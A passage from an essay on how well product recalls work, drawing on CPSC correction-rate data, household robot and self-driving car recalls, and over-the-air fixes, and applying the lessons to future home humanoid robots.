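| Harm reported up to the recall | 46 fires | At least 750 fires | More than 150 incidents, including one death |
| Harm reported later | About 450 fires in total by 2016, and four possible deaths | Unknown | Unknown |
| Share corrected | Unknown | About 32% by mid-2019 | Unknown |

Both American companies received clear reports of failures and still took more than a year to recall their products, so hearing about a failure does not guarantee a correction. A humanoid's maker could delay even longer in good faith, because a robot that knocked a pan off a stove may work perfectly the next day and is less obviously defective than a burnt dehumidifier. The maker could also use Peloton's argument and blame parents for letting a toddler into the kitchen.

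### How many recalled products companies correct

The *correction rate* is the share of recalled units that have been repaired, replaced or refunded. At a July 2017 workshop, CPSC staff presented figures from 865 closed cases. The overall correction rate was about 65%, but the rate for products already in consumers' hands was only around 6% (CPSC, *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts*, 2018). The agency's written summary, *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018), includes the 65% figure but not the 6% figure, which appears in the slides.

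The two numbers differ because a shop can take a whole pallet off sale in an afternoon. Suppose a company recalls 1,000 heaters, of which 660 are still in warehouses and shops and 340 are in homes. If it corrects 95% of the first group and 6% of the second, it has corrected 627 + 20 = 647 heaters, or 65%. About 320 of the 353 remaining heaters are in homes, where they can start a fire. A household robot sold directly to its buyers would have hardly any stock in shops, so the figure for consumers is the relevant one.

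Even 6% may be too high. Nancy Cowles of Kids In Danger pointed out that unsuccessful recalls tend to stay open longer, so a study of closed cases leaves many of them out. And when the remedy was a repair kit, CPSC knew how many people had asked for one but not how many had installed it.

The consumer correction rate varied with price, from 4% for products under $20 to about 32% for those costing $10,000 or more. A $20,000 humanoid would be in the top group, but at that rate two-thirds of the dangerous robots would remain uncorrected. Correction rates were lower for products that CPSC staff had provisionally judged hazardous than for those in the agency's faster programme for less serious cases.

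### What direct notice achieves

When a company could contact all or nearly all buyers directly, the consumer correction rate was about 50%, compared with 6% when it relied on a press release. In one case described at the workshop, a maker of $8,000 bicycle frames used its list of buyers to write to all 425 about a crack. Companies that can reach nearly all their buyers tend to sell fewer and more expensive products, so direct contact probably does not explain the whole difference.

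Child car seats offer a better comparison because the product stayed much the same. In 1993 American manufacturers had to start including a postage-paid registration card with each seat. The share of owners who registered rose from 3% to an average of 27%, and the repair rate for recalled seats rose from 13.8% to 21.5%, according to CPSC's *Recall Notification Technology* (2012). If nothing else changed, three additional registrations led to about one additional repair. Direct notice helps, but many owners who receive it still don't get the repair.

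People may respond better to a recall when they depend on the product and understand the danger. Correction rates were very high for two recalls in CPSC's data that involved personal emergency transmitters, used to call for help. The companies knew how to reach the users, and the transmitters might not have worked in an emergency. A recall of a robot that helps a frail person at home could get a similar response if the owner can manage without the robot while it is away for repair.

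Even a complete list of owners does not guarantee that every recalled product gets corrected. Car owners are registered, yet car recalls reached only about 72%, according to a summary of an older CPSC meeting. Addresses also go out of date. Nearly 12% of Americans moved house between 2010 and 2011, as did 18% of children aged one to four. Families with young children, whom a robot maker most needs to reach, are therefore among the hardest to reach by post. An account on the robot would still reach them after a move, but a second-hand buyer might never open one.

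### Owners who threw the product away

A low correction rate does not prove that dangerous products are still in use. At the 2017 workshop, the lawyer Charles Samuels said that CPSC had used the wrong measure for decades. He said it should estimate how many units people still use, and count owners who repair the product themselves, throw it away or change how they use it. CPSC staff had written in 2012 that the correction rate "likely underestimates" the success of a recall. GAO agreed that a single measure is not enough, and gave the example of a toy from a fast-food meal, which a parent would throw away rather than send back for a replacement.

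Whirlpool's correction rate depends heavily on the denominator. By mid-2019 the company had corrected about 1.7 million of the 5.3 million dryers it had sold, or 32%. It estimated that at most 500,000 uncorrected dryers were still in use. If so, it had corrected at least 1.7 / (1.7 + 0.5), or 77%, of the dryers that would have remained a fire risk without a correction, and people had got rid of at least 3.1 million others. Whirlpool had an interest in a low estimate, and it is hard for anyone else to check.

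This argument makes the problem smaller but does not remove it. In three of CPSC's 865 cases, somebody died after the company had announced the recall, and three of the deaths linked to Gree's dehumidifiers came more than eight years after that company's recall. At the workshop, a representative of the retailer Target proposed judging a recall by whether any further incidents occur. Cowles replied that a child can die five or ten years after a recall, so one that seems successful may still fail later.

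CPSC often lacks basic data on the progress of recalls. Companies are supposed to send monthly progress reports during a recall, but GAO found that a quarter of them had submitted reports for fewer than half of the required months. In 2024 Kids In Danger judged only 36% of such reports sufficient, and those it could analyse showed that companies had corrected 22% of recalled children's products (Grubola and Han, 2024, *Nonprofit dedicated to protecting children releases report on recall effectiveness*).

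CPSC staff also check recalls themselves, for example by visiting shops, but they do not consistently focus on the most dangerous products. GAO found that one recall of about 1,800 units, with two reported injuries, received 20 checks, while another of more than 217,000 units, with 115 injuries, received 15.

### Recalls of household robots

Regulators have recalled several household robots, although none that resembles a humanoid. The table lists six American recalls.

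| Product and year | Units in the US | Reports | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawnBott mowers, 2008 | 530 | 1 | Blades kept turning when someone lifted the mower, and a foot could reach them |
| Husqvarna mowers, 2022 | 1,400 | 5, all in Europe | Battery could overheat |
| STIHL docking stations for mowers, 2023 | 2,700 | 8 | Moisture could short-circuit the circuit board |
| Aiper Elite Pro pool cleaners, 2023 | 22,000 | 17 | Battery could overheat if the owner charged it without the adapter |
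| Aiper Seagull Pro pool cleaners, 2025 | 32,660 | 19 | Charging adapter could overheat |
| Wybotics pool cleaners, 2026 | 5,000 | 10 | Battery could overheat |

Injuries were rare and minor. CPSC (2008) reports that one LawnBott owner lifted the mower and suffered small cuts. One Aiper owner burned a fingertip, according to CPSC. The fires mostly damaged property. CPSC's *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (2026) reports nine such fires, some when the robot was not charging. In CPSC's *STIHL Incorporated Recalls Docking Stations Sold with STIHL iMOW Robotic Lawn Mowers* (2023), two of the eight reports of overheating involved a fire.

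Excluding Husqvarna, whose incidents all happened abroad, these companies recalled about 63,000 units after 55 reports, or about one report per 1,100 units. Encouragingly, a handful of complaints can be enough to correct a whole product line. It probably helps that a melted charger is easy to recognise and that an engineer can take it apart to find the cause, whereas a wrong movement by a learned model leaves no such evidence.

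The Aiper recalls also show that a correction can fail. Owners of the Elite Pro could exchange it for a Seagull Pro, but in March 2025, CPSC's *Aiper Seagull Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* (2025) announced that the replacement could also overheat while charging. An owner who followed the first recall may therefore have exchanged one fire hazard for another, and CPSC would count that exchange as a successful correction in its statistics.

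### No known recall over a household robot's decisions

All six recalls concern blades, batteries, chargers or circuits. No regulator appears to have recalled a household robot because its software chose a dangerous action. CPSC's *Recall List* contains 40 recalls from 5 November to 3 December 2026, and the only robot among them is a magnetic toy whose parts a child could swallow.

The closest case is a British recall of Honda's Miimo robotic mower. According to Honda's *About Miimo*, the mower detects a collision when its cover shifts against the frame and moves a magnetised shaft across a sensor. *Honda Miimo Robotic Lawn Mower*, from the UK's product safety office (OPSS), explains that this mechanism could stick after many collisions, so that the mower no longer detected obstacles and might injure a vulnerable person in its way. The cause was a manufacturing defect in one part, which engineers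 can find and replace, although to a child on the lawn the robot would seem to have failed to see her.

There are several possible reasons for the lack of recalls over decisions, and they have very different implications:

- Hardly any robots that use vision-language-action models are in private homes, so there has been little opportunity for them to hurt anyone.
- Vacuum cleaners often make bad decisions, such as driving into a pile of toys, but they are too light and weak for most of these to be dangerous.
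- People may not recognise a bad decision as a defect. A parent who finds a broken glass may blame bad luck, and a maker may treat each case as a one-off.
- The maker may correct the behaviour with an over-the-air update and never announce a recall.

The first reason is enough to explain the lack of recalls for humanoids, so that lack is no evidence that they make safe decisions. The second reason is probably the most important for vacuum cleaners, because millions have been in use for more than twenty years and a common, serious hazard would very likely have come to light.

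The third reason could become important once stronger robots arrive. Before the Aiper Elite Pro was recalled, its maker had 17 reports from 22,000 units. Suppose a fault in a robot's judgement caused just as many incidents, but owners recognised and reported only a tenth as many. The maker would have one or two reports, with no burnt part to examine, and could easily decide that nothing was wrong.

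Recalls of self-driving cars show that a product can be recalled over a decision its software makes. In February 2024 Waymo recalled the software of 444 robotaxis after two of them hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and the software mispredicted where the pickup would go. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars after one of them struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The software misjudged the type of collision, so the car pulled over instead of staying put, and dragged her along the road.

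Both companies had to report crashes to a regulator, which could question them about what the software had done. Without comparable rules for home robots, the number of recalls for bad decisions by the robots could stay at zero even if such decisions became common.

### Repairs sent over the internet

An over-the-air update could avoid the main weakness of ordinary recalls, because the owner doesn't have to fill in a form or post anything. In October 2021, an update to a test version of Tesla's driving software caused false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla sent out a correction and recalled the 11,704 affected cars. Six days after the faulty update, all but 17 had the corrected software, a correction rate above 99.8%, compared with around 6% for consumer products in CPSC's data. The drivers were enthusiasts who had volunteered to test the software, so a robot maker should not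 expect to do quite as well, but their enthusiasm alone can't explain such a large difference.

The same incident shows the main danger, since an update had also caused the problem. A maker can limit this risk by sending each update to a few robots first, but this delays the correction for everybody else. Suppose a known fault injures one person per 100,000 robot-hours in a fleet of 10,000 robots working two hours a day. That is one injury every five days. If the maker sends out the correction gradually over two weeks, half the fleet is still uncorrected on average, and the expected number of injuries during the rollout is 14 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.4. It would be better to bar all the robots from the dangerous chore on the first day, then restore it to each robot along with the correction. Blocking a chore such as carrying hot pans is a simple change, and much less likely to cause new accidents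 than a retrained model.

Husqvarna's mower recall is the only one of the six that relied on a software update. The way the mower charged had put unusual stress on its battery, according to Husqvarna's *Automower® 435X AWD and Automower® 535 AWD robotic lawnmowers recalled*. Software can make charging gentler, but it cannot repair a battery that is already worn. In the United States, the company pushed the update to the mowers and told owners to download it, and it also gave a new battery to owners whose mowers had been through more than 1,200 charging cycles, according to CPSC's *Husqvarna Recalls All-Wheel Drive Robotic Lawnmowers Due to Fire Hazard* (2022).

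In Australia, owners had to install the update through an app before using or charging the mower again, according to the consumer regulator ACCC. A second update could shut the mower down after a certain number of charging cycles, which protects even owners who never read a recall notice. This works well for a mower because nobody is hurt when it stops working. But if a robot helps an elderly person out of bed, its maker would need to arrange other help before shutting it down.

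### Who is left out of an update

A robot that is offline, out of storage space or resold may keep its old software for months. Robot makers can measure how many robots have been updated, which appliance companies mostly cannot do for their products. Suppose a maker has sold 10,000 robots, 9,000 of them connected to its servers in the past month, and 8,500 of those have the corrected software. The correction rate is 85% of all robots sold and 94% of those known to be in use. The maker should report both figures and try to contact the owners of the other 1,000 robots, some of which may be in storage and others still in use offline. It could also design the robot to stop doing hazardous chores if it has not checked for safety updates in, say, 30 days.

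Commercial decisions can also exclude people from safety fixes. After the Tread+ recall, Peloton introduced a software lock that required a passcode before the belt would move. At first the lock worked only for owners who paid for a monthly subscription. After criticism, Peloton gave owners without a subscription three free months of membership. 1X offers NEO by subscription or outright purchase, and it should make sure that safety updates never depend on which one a family chose.

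An update can also reach every affected product without removing the hazard. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent out an update that added warnings and checks. Four months later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was enough, because it knew of 20 crashes involving cars with the new software. NHTSA also noted that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The correction rate, the usual measure of a recall, was close to 100%, but it doesn't measure whether the new software worked.

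### Corrections that nobody announces

Because software is easy to update, a company can correct a hazard without telling anyone. In September 2021, while NHTSA was investigating crashes between Teslas and parked emergency vehicles, Tesla sent out an update that helped its cars recognise flashing emergency lights in the dark. The agency wrote to ask why Tesla had not filed a recall, and pointed out that a carmaker must file one when it corrects a safety defect, even through an over-the-air update.

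When a company corrects a fault without first announcing it, the homes that receive the correction are protected sooner than if the company had waited for lawyers to approve a public notice. Waymo had finished updating its robotaxis a month before it filed the recall over the towed truck. If the law penalised companies for correcting first and announcing later, some might leave people at risk for longer.

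But without an announcement, a family whose child was scalded a week before the update would not learn that the maker knew about the fault. Owners of offline robots would have no reason to reconnect them. An engineer at a competing company would not think to test her own robot with the same pan, and researchers who count recalls would think that robots never made dangerous decisions.

Industry representatives at the 2017 workshop argued that consumers were already "fatigued" by recalls, and a robot with monthly updates could add a dozen notices a year. This is a good reason not to send every owner an alarming e-mail, but it doesn't justify keeping safety corrections secret. The maker could list each correction in a public register, with the hazard, the affected versions and the number of known incidents, and contact owners only when they need to do something.

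### Do companies learn from their recalls?

A recall corrects one fault, but iterative deployment also requires the company to make fewer mistakes afterwards. The best-known study of whether companies do so is *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (2004) by Pamela Haunschild and Mooweon Rhee. They examined car recalls in the United States between 1966 and 1999, comparing those that carmakers began voluntarily with those that the regulator brought about. Carmakers had fewer involuntary recalls after voluntary ones, and learned less from recalls that were forced on them. Haunschild and Rhee attribute this partly to shallower learning, because a company under pressure tends to do what the regulator demands without looking for deeper causes.

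Another possible explanation is that a carmaker that starts recalling cars early leaves the regulator fewer recalls to order, so its involuntary recalls could fall even if its cars had as many defects as before. In a later study, Kartik Kalaignanam, Tarun Kushwaha and Meike Eilert (2013) avoided part of this problem by also counting injuries. They studied 27 makes of car from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls in later years. Some of this could be chance, since an unusually bad year is likely to be followed by a better one. But together the two studies are reasonable evidence that carmakers learn from recalls.

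Robot makers are less certain to learn as much. Large carmakers have decades of experience, and their regulator receives crash reports from the police and other drivers. A young robot company has neither. The word "voluntary" is also poor evidence that a company recalled a household product willingly, because nearly all CPSC recalls are officially voluntary, including those a company agrees to only after a public dispute, as Peloton did.

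Reputation can also influence when companies issue recalls. In *Hiding in the Herd* (2022), Ujjal Mukherjee, George Ball and colleagues found that almost three-quarters of American car recalls came in clusters, and that share prices fell more for the first company in a cluster than for those that followed. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for another to go first. The first recall of a humanoid over a dangerous decision would probably attract a lot of attention, so makers might prefer to correct similar faults quietly until a competitor has issued one.

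At CPSC's workshop, Kitty Pilarz of the toy company Mattel said that during a recall, Mattel asks which of its own tests or procedures should have caught the problem, and changes them. A robot maker could learn more from a failure by doing the same. Suppose a robot has knocked a pan of hot water off a stove. The quick correction is to train the robot to keep its elbow away from pan handles. Engineers who asked Mattel's question would look into why no test kitchen had contained a pan with its handle sticking out, and what else people leave on their stoves that the tests do not include.
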